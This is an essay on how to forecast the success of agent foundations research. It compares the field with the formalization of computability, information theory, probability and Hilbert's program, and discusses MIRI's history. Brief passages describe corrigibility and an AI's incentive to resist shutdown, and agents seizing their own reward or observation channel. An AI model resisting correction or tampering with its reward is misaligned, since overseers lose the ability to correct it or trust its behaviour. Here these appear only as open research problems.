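# Should agent foundations be compared to mathematics, physics or philosophy?

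## What is agent foundations, and what is a reference class?

Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason and decide. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal, including people, animals and AI systems. The field's founders expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, and they wanted to understand such a machine well enough to predict what it would do. Researchers in the field work mainly with definitions, theorems and thought experiments. They have proved a number of results, but nobody has finished the theory, and it is unclear when, or whether, anyone will.

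People usually forecast the field's chances of success by comparison. Some compare it to completed branches of mathematics, some to unsettled disputes in physics, and some to problems that philosophers have argued over since antiquity. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts.

### What the theory would have to cover

Agent foundations takes its name from a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It listed problems that they thought people could work on before anyone knew how to build a smarter-than-human machine. They argued that testing would not be enough, because a capable search process finds solutions its designers never considered. Their example is a genetic algorithm meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on its circuit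 board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of exactly what problem a system should solve and exactly why a given practical system should be expected to solve it. They hoped to do for intelligence in general what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that works back through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but anyone who understands this procedure can say what a practical chess program is approximating.

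Much of the difficulty arises because a real agent is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about, made of the same parts and smaller than the whole. The best-known earlier theory, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model, leaves this out. Its predictor sits outside the environment, receives one bit at a time and guesses the next. The possible worlds are all those that a computer program could generate. Simpler worlds count as more likely (in the usual version, a program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ), and the predictor's score depends on how well it guesses. This defines the problem completely and exactly. But if the predictor is inside the world, the only possible worlds are those that contain that predictor. Soares and Fallenstein could not say which worlds those are, what simplicity means among them, or how to score the predictor.

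Exactness alone is not enough either, because formalization here means replacing a vague concept with an exact mathematical definition that captures what mattered in it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a measure of intelligence on a relative of Solomonoff's model, in which the agent also acts and tries to maximize a reward that depends on what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein called the measure insightful but noted that the agents that do well on it would probably be those that seize control of their own observation channel, like a thermostat that heats its sensor instead of the room. Legg and Hutter's definition is therefore exact but misses part of what people wanted from a definition of intelligence.

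Four other problems come up repeatedly in the literature. One, in decision theory, is what an agent should choose when someone has already acted on an accurate prediction of its choice. An AI may face this situation because it is a program, and another party may run a copy of it in advance. Another problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one has not computed but that follow from what one already knows. The definition of pi fixes its quadrillionth decimal digit, but a person who has not calculated that digit can sensibly give each of the ten candidates a 10% chance. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from its beliefs.

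The agenda also covers trust in one's successors, under the name Vingean reflection. An agent that builds a smarter version of itself cannot predict everything the new version will do, so it needs a more general reason to rely on it. It cannot simply require a proof that whatever the successor proves is true, because by Löb's theorem a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Finally, corrigibility means that an agent lets its makers correct it, change it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist this, because it can no longer pursue them once it is switched off.

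### What happened at MIRI

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the agenda at a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue beneficial goals. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013, and the agenda followed in 2014.

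Four years later, in *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the purpose of the work as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He did not expect solutions to tell engineers directly how to build a safe system. He gave infinity as an example of deconfusion. At ten he was confused about it (what happens if one subtracts it from both sides of an equation?), and so, he wrote, were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

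Progress of this kind is hard to measure. A problem is well-posed when it is stated exactly enough for people to agree whether a proposed answer solves it. Soares thought that alignment as a whole was not yet well-posed, because he could not name the problem precisely. He also granted that the case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

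In 2017 MIRI began an engineering-heavy research program, separate from agent foundations, to look for new foundations for optimization as an alternative to the methods behind modern machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed", and that he did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the underlying theory. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which continued. The same update described Scott Garrabrant's and Vanessa Kosoy's theoretical work on agents as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year. Over the next two years the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

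MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave the institute at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic as AI advanced about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In the comments, someone who was helping the researchers find a new home thought the most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organization that would host them individually. Abram Demski, who had worked in the program, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported his plans for independent research. By December, MIRI (2024) was writing that alignment research in general, including its own, "has gone far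 too slowly to prevent disaster".

MIRI's verdict of "too slowly" is a judgment against a deadline. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate was that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive in 9 years, and the mean was 14.6. A theory that takes thirty years would miss that deadline badly, though a historian of mathematics might consider that fast. So we can learn little from MIRI's verdict about whether a theory of agents exists, or whether the search for one has gone worse than such searches normally do. To answer those questions, we need to look at the record of other searches.

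### One case, many classes

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within that class. Forecasting from the base rate is called taking the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the new case, such as which steps are missing, how able the researchers are, and how the work has gone recently.

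MIRI's 2017 program shows why people distrust the inside view. In 2018 Soares wrote that the researchers had watched one line of inquiry open up after another, and that none of them expected the work to die soon. About two years later he gave up on it as his main effort. A forecaster taking the outside view would have paid less attention to how the work felt and asked how often attempts to replace the foundations of a whole technology succeed. One disappointment does not prove that the outside view is better, and the outside view has a serious problem of its own.

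The problem is that every case belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn used the example of an insurer who wants to know the chance that a man called John Smith will live another year. Suppose that 98% of men aged thirty survive the year, as do 90% of residents of India and 20% of men with cancer. Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. The insurer can put his chance at 98%, 90% or 20%, depending on which class it uses, even though all three rates are correct.

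The natural reply is to use the narrowest class available, and Venn agreed up to a point. Each extra detail leaves people who are more like Smith, but fewer of them, and eventually there are too few for reliable statistics. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, gave what became the standard rule, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works tolerably well when each class contains the next, but fails when the classes merely overlap and nobody has counted the people in the overlap.

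Venn had an example of that too. Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Nine in ten Englishmen get worse there, and nine in ten people with tuberculosis get better. Suppose, with made-up totals, that 900 of the 1,000 Englishmen who went got worse, that 450 of the 500 tuberculosis patients from all countries got better, and that 50 people belong to both groups. If all 50 got worse, the totals are still correct as long as 850 of the other 950 Englishmen got worse and all 450 foreign patients got better. If all 50 got better, the totals are correct as long as 900 of the other Englishmen and 50 of the foreign patients got worse. The two statistics are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 100% for people like Smith.

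On Reichenbach's view, a forecaster in this position should draw no conclusion. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible even without figures for the overlap. Venn said that, if forced to choose, he would go by the tuberculosis figures, because the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than his place of birth. That is sensible, but he based the choice on what he knew about lungs, which is the inside view, rather than on either table.

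Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every account of probability with enough content to guide decisions, not only those that equate probability with frequency. His remedy is to treat conditional probability as fundamental. On this view, Smith has no unconditional chance of surviving, only a chance given his age, a chance given his illness, and so on, and these do not contradict one another. Hájek conceded that this doesn't settle the practical question, since the insurer still has to decide which condition to use.

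The problem is worse for agent foundations than for Smith. The field's narrowest class, attempts to build a mathematical theory of embedded agents, has hardly any members besides the field itself, whose outcome is what the forecaster wants to know. The forecaster therefore has to use a wider class, and there are several candidates. The researchers prove theorems like mathematicians, seek a theory of things that exist in the world like physicists, and ask what it is rational to believe or choose like philosophers. Nobody has statistics for fields that do all three.

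The amount of effort to date depends on how one counts. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. On this view, a small group with the wrong concepts should be expected to progress slowly, and the slow progress could end suddenly. The comparison is itself a choice of reference class, and it uses a case in which somebody did find the right concepts.

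Ten years passed between the 2014 agenda and the team's departure from MIRI. If the field belongs with problems that mathematicians tend to solve within a few years of stating them exactly, ten years without a finished theory is alarming, and either the problem is unusually hard or the researchers are using the wrong approach. If it belongs with the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which physicists have disputed for about a century, or with philosophical puzzles older than algebra, then ten years is normal and a forecaster should learn almost nothing from it.

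## Is agent foundations like the mathematical theories that succeeded?

The most hopeful comparison likens agent foundations to mathematical theories that people have already completed. Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical work on agents MIRI praised in its 2020 update, made this comparison in a 2022 online discussion with Yudkowsky.

Kosoy had complained that MIRI was very keen on logic and causal networks (diagrams of which events cause which) and mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can learn from data. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that MIRI had looked "under some street lights where the light was better", like the man in the joke who looks for his keys under a lamp although he dropped them elsewhere. He thought the people blundering around in the dark weren't helping much. MIRI also wanted to train newcomers on problems with sharp formal criteria, so that even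 an inexperienced thinker would accept that an answer was wrong.

If MIRI's formal problems were a training exercise, Kosoy thought MIRI could move on. If MIRI had picked them because it despaired of the real problem, she thought the despair was premature, because people had a "not-bad track record" on questions of this type. Over the previous century, they had repeatedly turned imprecise concepts into mathematical theories, with little data to help. Her examples were expected utility theory, game theory, the Church–Turing thesis, information theory, complexity theory and Solomonoff induction.

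All six also look like parts of a theory of agents. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected utility theory is about choosing between gambles. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, never prefers in a circle, has no infinitely strong preferences, and keeps its preference between two gambles when each is mixed with the same third one. Then we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Game theory extends this to several agents. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what an agent could work out by following rules, complexity theory what it could work out in a reasonable time, and information theory how much it can learn from a signal. Solomonoff's model covers prediction. Kosoy concluded that researchers "just" (her quotation marks) had to add more chapters to the same novel.

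She limited her claim to the theory of rational agents. She agreed that the whole project of avoiding disaster from AI was in some ways unprecedented, and said there might not be enough time. She guessed that one reply would be that the earlier theories were the work of geniuses without equals today. Yudkowsky did not answer her in that thread.

### How computability became exact

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a finite procedure that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true however its terms are interpreted. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", and mathematicians can state most of their theories in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, the valid formulas are exactly the provable ones, so the procedure would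 also decide which formulas are provable.

Hilbert had some reason for expecting the procedure to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), he and Paul Bernays had already found one for the logic of whole statements joined by words like "and" and "or". Leopold Löwenheim's work of 1915 had dealt with formulas about the properties of single things, but formulas about relations between things still lacked a procedure.

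Proving that no procedure exists requires an exact definition of "procedure", because the proof has to cover every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. Proving Hilbert right would not have required a definition, since someone could have written the procedure down and other logicians would have recognized it as one. At the time, the concept was informal. A method counted as effective if it consisted of finitely many exact instructions, finished after finitely many steps, needed only a person with pencil and paper, and required no insight, but nobody had an exact account of what "no insight" meant.

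Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, offered two definitions of a calculable function. The first was that the function is λ-definable, meaning that a certain kind of repeated substitution gives its values. The second was that it is recursive, meaning that its values follow by simple rules from a set of equations, in the way that 0! = 1 and (n + 1)! = (n + 1) × n! determine every factorial. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. But Gödel, whose work had shaped the idea of a recursive function, thought Church's proposal to use λ-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Church reported in a letter of November 1935. Emil Post objected to the word "definition". He argued that Church was making a hypothesis about what people can calculate, and that calling it a definition hid the need to keep checking it.

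Alan Turing, a young mathematician at Cambridge, came to the problem through a 1935 lecture by Max Newman. Newman remembered telling the class that a constructive process is purely mechanical, and perhaps even that a machine could do it. Turing then asked what sort of machine. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) looked for the answer by analyzing how a person calculates. At the time, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations by rote.

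The analysis removes every part of the person's work that doesn't affect the result. The person writes symbols on squared paper, and a single strip of squares is enough. There can be only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. For similar reasons, only finitely many states of mind matter. Each elementary step changes at most one symbol or moves the person's attention to a square a limited distance away, and it may also change the state of mind. What happens next depends only on the present state of mind and the symbols in view. So a machine with one internal setting for each state of mind can do everything the person does.

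Turing also answered readers who distrusted talk of states of mind. He imagined a human computer who does one step at each sitting and then leaves a written note on how to continue. The note, which consists of ordinary symbols, can replace the state of mind.

Once procedures were machines, Turing could put them all in a numbered list and prove things about the whole list. Suppose that one machine, the tester, could read the description of any machine and determine whether it will go on printing digits forever. Turing used the tester to build another machine, which goes down the list, picks out the machines that pass, and prints the first digit of the first one, the second digit of the second one, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own description. If the tester fails it, it skips itself and carries on printing forever, so the tester was wrong. If the tester passes it, the next digit it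 must print is the same digit it is trying to work out, so it gets stuck, and the tester was wrong again. The tester therefore cannot exist. Turing then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. Hilbert's procedure could decide all these formulas, and one could use those decisions to build the tester, so Hilbert's procedure cannot exist either. Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier, using his own definitions.

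All of this depends on the definition being right, and Turing admitted that any argument for it would be an appeal to intuition and "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". Nobody can prove that an exact concept matches a vague one. Besides the analysis of the human computer, he gave examples of numbers his machines can calculate, including π, e and every real root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. He also proved that the machines compute exactly what is λ-definable. Substitution, equations and a clerk with a pencil are very different starting points, so if the definitions had been arbitrary, they would probably have differed on what is computable.

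The agreement among the definitions was strong evidence, though they could all have missed the same thing. Gödel seems to have accepted Church's thesis only after he saw Turing's version. Turing had explained why a person following rules can compute only what a Turing machine can, and Gödel later called this analysis correct beyond any doubt.

People still disagree about the scope of the Church-Turing thesis, though nobody in the dispute doubts the mathematics. The philosopher Jack Copeland holds that Church and Turing never meant the thesis to apply to machines in general. *Turing* (2002), in the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, rejects this on the ground that Church's own account of computability covered every finitely defined machine.

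### What Shannon defined and what he left out

The definition of information, another case on Kosoy's list, won acceptance in a different way. By 1948 people had been sending telegrams for about a century. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had worked on the theory of telegraph transmission in the 1920s, and Hartley had measured the information in a message by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. Claude Shannon, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, extended this work to account for noisy lines and for some messages being likelier than others.

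Shannon's measure applies to a source of messages. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the source produces on average

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

bits per message. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives about 0.47, because the result is seldom a surprise. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula satisfies three reasonable requirements. One of them is that breaking a choice into two successive choices should not alter the total. But he did not rest his case on this proof, and said that the real justification of the definition would lie in its consequences.

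The definition leaves out meaning entirely. In his introduction to Shannon's theory, Warren Weaver warned that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as regards information (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*). Shannon left out meaning, which many people would have considered central, because an engineer has to build a system that works for whichever message the sender chooses, whatever it means.

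The consequences proved him right. A record of 1,000 tosses of the 90% coin can be compressed, on average, into roughly 470 binary digits, and no method can do appreciably better. A more surprising result is that a message can be sent over a noisy line with almost perfect accuracy without becoming almost infinitely slow. Simple repetition can't achieve this. Suppose a line flips each binary digit with a probability of 11%. If the sender repeats every digit three times and the receiver goes by the majority, the error rate falls to about 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition reduces the errors further but also slows the message further, so almost perfect accuracy by this method would require an almost infinitely slow message.

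Every noisy channel has a capacity, which is the most information per digit sent that the received signal can carry about the transmitted one. For a line that randomly flips 11% of the binary digits sent, the capacity is 1 bit minus the information in one toss of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time, or about 0.5 bits. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, here about half a message digit per digit sent, the sender can make the chance of error as small as desired by encoding long stretches of the message together. He also proved that this is impossible at any rate above capacity.

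An engineer who had never heard of Shannon's measure of information could still ask how fast a message can be sent over a noisy line without errors. The answer turned out to be a formula that uses this measure. That result is much better evidence for the definition than its plausibility is. It also made it easy to accept that the measure ignores what messages mean, because nobody needed meaning to solve the problem. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is just as exact, but no comparable result supports it.

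Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist without giving engineers a practical one. Codes that came close to Shannon's limit with a practical amount of computation appeared only in the 1990s. A finished theory of agents could similarly prove theorems about a machine without showing anyone how to build it.

### How long the successes took

The two cases look quick, but their speed depends heavily on where one starts the clock. The table adds probability and expected utility.

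| Theory | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability, from Hilbert's question | 1928: Hilbert and Ackermann ask for a decision procedure | 1936: Church and Turing | 8 |
| Computability, from Leibniz's idea | 1670s: Leibniz hopes to reduce reasoning to calculation | 1936: Church and Turing | about 260 |
| Information | 1924: Nyquist on the speed of telegraphs | 1948: Shannon | 24 |
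| Probability | 1654: Pascal and Fermat exchange letters on gambling | 1933: Kolmogorov's axioms | 279 |
| Expected utility | 1738: Daniel Bernoulli values money by its usefulness | 1944: von Neumann and Morgenstern | 206 |

Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, wanted a method that would let people in a dispute say "Let us calculate", in metaphysics and ethics as well as in mathematics. Two years before his death he was still hoping for talented young assistants to help him work it out. Hilbert's group in Göttingen regarded him as the founder of their approach, so he is a reasonable starting point. Another is Ramon Llull, who around 1300 imagined a general technique for answering questions and is supposed to have built devices with rotating discs for the purpose. Counting from Llull to 1936 gives more than 600 years, while counting from a 1917 lecture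 in which Hilbert called for a study of decidability gives 19.

The time probability took also depends on where one starts counting. Andrei Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, 279 years after Pascal and Fermat's letters on games of chance but only 33 years after Hilbert put the axioms of probability on his list of problems. In both probability and computability, most of the time went into turning a loose idea into a definite request, which mathematicians then met within decades. A forecast for agent foundations therefore depends on which stage the field has reached. If the 2014 agenda was a definite request like Hilbert's, the field has already taken longer than computability did, but if it was more like Leibniz's hope, the field has barely begun. Soares wrote in 2018 that he could not state the alignment problem precisely, which sounds more like Leibniz, although some items on the agenda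 are much closer to being well-posed.

The finish dates are also less firm than they look. Insurers used probability long before Kolmogorov gave it axioms, and economists used Bernoulli's idea long before it had any. A theory of agents might likewise be of some use well before it was complete.

### Was Turing trying to build computers?

Three years after Kosoy's exchange with Yudkowsky, the agent foundations researcher Alex Altair drew a similar comparison in more detail. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that the field differs from both ordinary science and ordinary mathematics because it studies something in the real world with almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair thought computer science was the closest match. Computation is the same thing whether gears, transistors or people carry it out, so once researchers had a good definition, they could make progress without checking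 it against physical machines.

Some experience is still necessary. In *Agent foundations*, Altair doubted that Archimedes could have worked out the theory of computation, since nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thought that people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, could have done it if they had believed that the world depended on it. Altair added that people invented general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers. Researchers today have plenty of experience with agents, so on this view they need no experiments to get started.

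Altair also claimed that Turing was not doing mathematics for its own sake and wanted to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers". Two readers disputed this. One, gjm, had the impression that Turing's practical work on computers grew out of the theory, not the other way around. The other, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed the theory as a tool to solve Hilbert's problem, which was pure mathematics. Altair replied that the claim had been only an impression, held without much confidence.

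The readers were right, as far as the written evidence goes. Hilbert's problem is in the title of Turing's paper, and Newman didn't mention building anything when he recalled how the work began. The paper does describe a universal machine, which, like almost every modern computer, can do the work of any other machine after reading its description. But it presents the machine as mathematics, and Turing didn't produce his own design for an electronic computer until nine years later.

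Altair's main point does not depend on Turing's motive, because Turing did analyze a real activity from an armchair and the analysis did turn out to be useful. But the correction matters because Turing had a definite problem, posed by somebody else, and could tell when he had solved it. The practical benefits came later, and he did not have to aim at them. Agent foundations is supposed to produce a particular benefit, safer AI, and preferably soon. Shannon would have been a better example for Altair, because he worked for a telephone company and wanted to solve an engineering problem. But telephones already existed when Shannon developed his theory, whereas Altair worries about powerful agents that the essay treats as still to come.

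### What a theory of agents shares with these theories

In some respects, agent foundations resembles the mathematical theories that succeeded. People talk sensibly about agents without a definition of an agent, just as clerks calculated without a definition of calculation. An agent could apparently be made of cells or circuits. Examples of agents are easy to find, so researchers do not have to wait for a new instrument.

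An anonymous critic of Altair's essay thought this proved little, since computation might be "sort of a one-off" in how neatly it can be formalized. The critic accused Altair of assuming that agency can be formalized well too, which was the point at issue. Computation is not unique, since information and probability have also been formalized well, but a list containing only successes can't show that such concepts are common.

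Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic, suggested that agents might belong with complex systems such as organisms or economies. Researchers can prove some neat theorems about these systems, but they have to observe or simulate much of the behavior because there is no quicker way to predict it. Sometimes the observation comes before the theory. Biologists noticed that an animal's metabolic rate rises more slowly than its weight (roughly as weight to the power ¾, a pattern known as Kleiber's law), and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this from the geometry of the networks that carry resources through the body. Probably no one would have looked for that derivation without the measurements.

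A theory of agents also lacks the kind of evidence that settled the earlier cases. The rival definitions of computability agreed about every function, but rival decision theories lead to opposite choices when someone has already acted on a prediction of what the agent will do. Agent foundations was set up to solve problems of this kind. The theories agree more in simpler situations, where the work is already finished. In 1954 Leonard Savage started from different assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern and still arrived at maximizing expected utility.

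Also, not all the theories on Kosoy's list have something like the capacity theorem. A contributor to another online discussion, *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, asked what observation could count against expected utility theory. If a person breaks the axioms, this shows only that the person doesn't obey them, and doesn't refute the theory. This isn't a defect in a piece of mathematics, but it means that expected utility theory has succeeded in a weaker sense than Shannon's theory, and a forecaster who puts both in one class is averaging over different outcomes.

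The most serious difference is that the successful theories left out the kind of complication that much of agent foundations puts back. Shannon ignored meaning, Turing ignored how long a calculation takes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did not ask where preferences come from. Each omission made the problem manageable. Work on logical uncertainty, by contrast, includes limits on computing power, and work on embedded agents includes the agent's own place in the world.

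Kosoy could answer that this has been done before. Complexity theory, which began in earnest in the 1960s, put time back into the theory of computation by adding to Turing's definition rather than replacing it. If embedded agents are like that, her image of further chapters is a good one. But Solomonoff's model may not be extendable in the same way, because it depends from the start on a predictor outside the world. *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, a review written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was skeptical of MIRI's research in other ways but agreed that Solomonoff induction and some related theories were unsatisfying. At least one of Kosoy's six chapters may need to be rewritten before anyone can add to it.

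Agent foundations might succeed completely as mathematics and still not give engineers a design that works. Hilbert asked for a procedure, and mathematicians proved that none exists. They rightly count this among the great results of the twentieth century, and Hilbert had said in 1900 that a proof of impossibility settles a problem as well as a solution does. A theory of agents could end the same way, for instance with a proof that no agent of a certain kind can have good enough reason to trust a smarter successor. That would settle a mathematical question and give engineers reason to avoid some designs, but they would still have to find one that works.

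## Does citing only successful theories bias the comparison?

Kosoy inferred from six successful theories that people have a decent record at making vague concepts exact. Her list leaves out the failures, which can cause survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by its successes because its failures are no longer visible. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many attempts people made.

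Suppose people made 12 serious attempts to formalize a concept over the century Kosoy had in mind. Six successes would then be a success rate of 50%, which would be good news for agent foundations. If people made 600 attempts, the same six successes would be a rate of 1%. Someone looking for six successes could find them in either case, so the list gives a forecaster almost no reason to believe in the higher rate.

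A second list of successful theories doesn't help much. Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory for many years, made one in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* to argue that philosophers make real progress. It runs from the first studies of gambling to subjective probability and the maximization of expected utility, so it overlaps with Kosoy's. The two lists aren't independent samples, because both draw on the same famous theories. Lists of philosophical problems may have the opposite bias and leave out successes, because, as a commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* pointed out, people stop calling a subject philosophy once they agree on what counts as success in it.

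### Which failures should count?

The anonymous critic of Altair's essay argued in 2025 that people outside academic mathematics hear a biased sample of stories. They read about ideas that mathematicians developed for their beauty and that later turned out to be useful, and conclude that elegance is a good sign that a theory will apply to the world. Nobody tells stories about the elegant mathematics that never found a use, which the critic thought was the vast majority of it. Yudkowsky likes to recall that Einstein was once asked what he would have done if astronomers had contradicted general relativity, and said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. The critic replied that this is one story, and that people give it too much weight because it is a good one.

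That is a fair warning about elegance, but the theories on Kosoy's list should be compared with all attempts to give an exact form to a concept people already used, not with all of pure mathematics. Turing was trying to capture what a clerk does, and Shannon what a telephone line carries. Most pure mathematicians are not trying to capture a concept from outside mathematics, so a theorem that is never applied is not a failed attempt to do so.

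The critic's other argument does concern such attempts. It relies on a comment by Connor Leahy, the founder of an AI company, on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Leahy doubted that a correct account of it exists, any more than "right preferences" do, but granted that there might be something deep there, as there had turned out to be with computation. The critic suggested that computation is a one-off, because Leahy's other examples, such as consciousness, make intuitive sense but nobody has formalized them well.

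Leahy was using computation for nearly the opposite purpose, as a reason not to rule out a deep answer elsewhere. His other examples are not all clear failures either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did formalize preferences, though they did not try to say which ones are right. And a list of one success and a few failures is no more a random sample than a list of six successes and no failures. To do better, we have to look at what happened to some of the attempts missing from Kosoy's list.

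### Leibniz's universal calculus

Leibniz hoped to settle disputes by calculation, and he wrote about this project, his "universal characteristic", throughout his working life. Fishburn and Hughes describe it as an international language, a scientific notation, an instrument of discovery and a method of proof.

One version, from 1679, gives each simple concept a prime number and each compound concept the product of the numbers of its parts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which Leibniz defined as a rational animal, is 6. The statement that all humans are animals is true because 6 is divisible by 2, and anyone can check other statements of this kind the same way.

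The scheme needs a complete list of simple concepts, a sort of alphabet of thought. According to *Leibniz, Gottfried Wilhelm*, an entry in the Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Leibniz made only a few attempts at the alphabet. He never managed to prove that such an alphabet was complete or that its concepts had no simpler parts.

Leibniz himself had been much more optimistic. He thought that "some selected men could finish the matter in five years" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Characteristica universalis*). He later complained that people had paid no more attention to the idea than if he had told them about a dream. He believed an obvious application would win them over, but he would have had to work out part of the characteristic before he could produce one.

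Church and Turing eventually proved that no procedure can decide every question in first-order logic, let alone ethics. The project's idea of an exact symbolic language for reasoning survived, and Gottlob Frege took it up in 1879.

### Frege's logic and Hilbert's program

Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic by defining the numbers in logical terms (three, roughly, is the collection of all collections with three members) and deriving the laws of arithmetic from the laws of logic. In 1902, after Frege had worked on this for more than twenty years, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction. Frege's logic allowed a collection for every property, including the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection is a member of itself if and only if it is not.

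In the three volumes of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to repair the damage. For a while Hilbert thought they had essentially succeeded. Richard Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that Hilbert had changed his mind by about 1920, mainly because one of their axioms did not look like a truth of logic. Hilbert concluded that nobody had reduced ordinary mathematics to logic and that perhaps nobody could. But he took from *Principia* the formal language he needed for his own attempt.

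In 1921 Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into axioms and then prove that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. Some mathematicians, including his former student Hermann Weyl, had come to distrust reasoning about infinite collections. Hilbert answered that any proof, even one about infinite collections, is a finite string of symbols. Mathematicians could study such strings using methods he called finitary, which are as safe as checking that two strokes followed by three make the same row as three followed by two. If these methods could show that no proof ever ends in "0 = 1", mathematicians could keep using infinity without fear of contradiction.

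His group also had a method for this. Suppose someone offers a proof of 0 = 1 that refers just once to an unspecified number with some property A. The method first replaces that number with 0. If all the proof's assumptions are still true, the proof derives a falsehood from truths by valid steps, which is impossible. If an assumption has become false, the reason can only be that some other number in the proof has property A and 0 does not. The method then uses that number instead of 0, which makes all the assumptions true, so the proof is again impossible. The method works well in simple cases but becomes extremely complex when such references occur inside one another.

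Several of the best logicians in Europe spent the 1920s on the harder cases. Wilhelm Ackermann published a flawed consistency proof. Von Neumann then gave a correct one, but only for a system without mathematical induction, which proves something about every number by passing from each number to the next. Ackermann devised a new method, and he and Bernays believed that it worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert told an international congress in 1928 that this work had established the consistency of number theory, and that only one elementary theorem remained to be proved for the theory of the real numbers.

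Two years later Gödel announced the first of the two theorems that ended the program. Formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, so "this system never proves 0 = 1" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which the system can express. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove this statement about itself. Hilbert's finitary methods were weaker than the systems he wanted to justify, so any finitary proof of a system's consistency could have been translated into a proof within that system, which Gödel had ruled out. Von Neumann, who had heard Gödel's first announcement, worked out the second theorem independently within weeks, and soon afterwards found a counterexample to Ackermann's new method.

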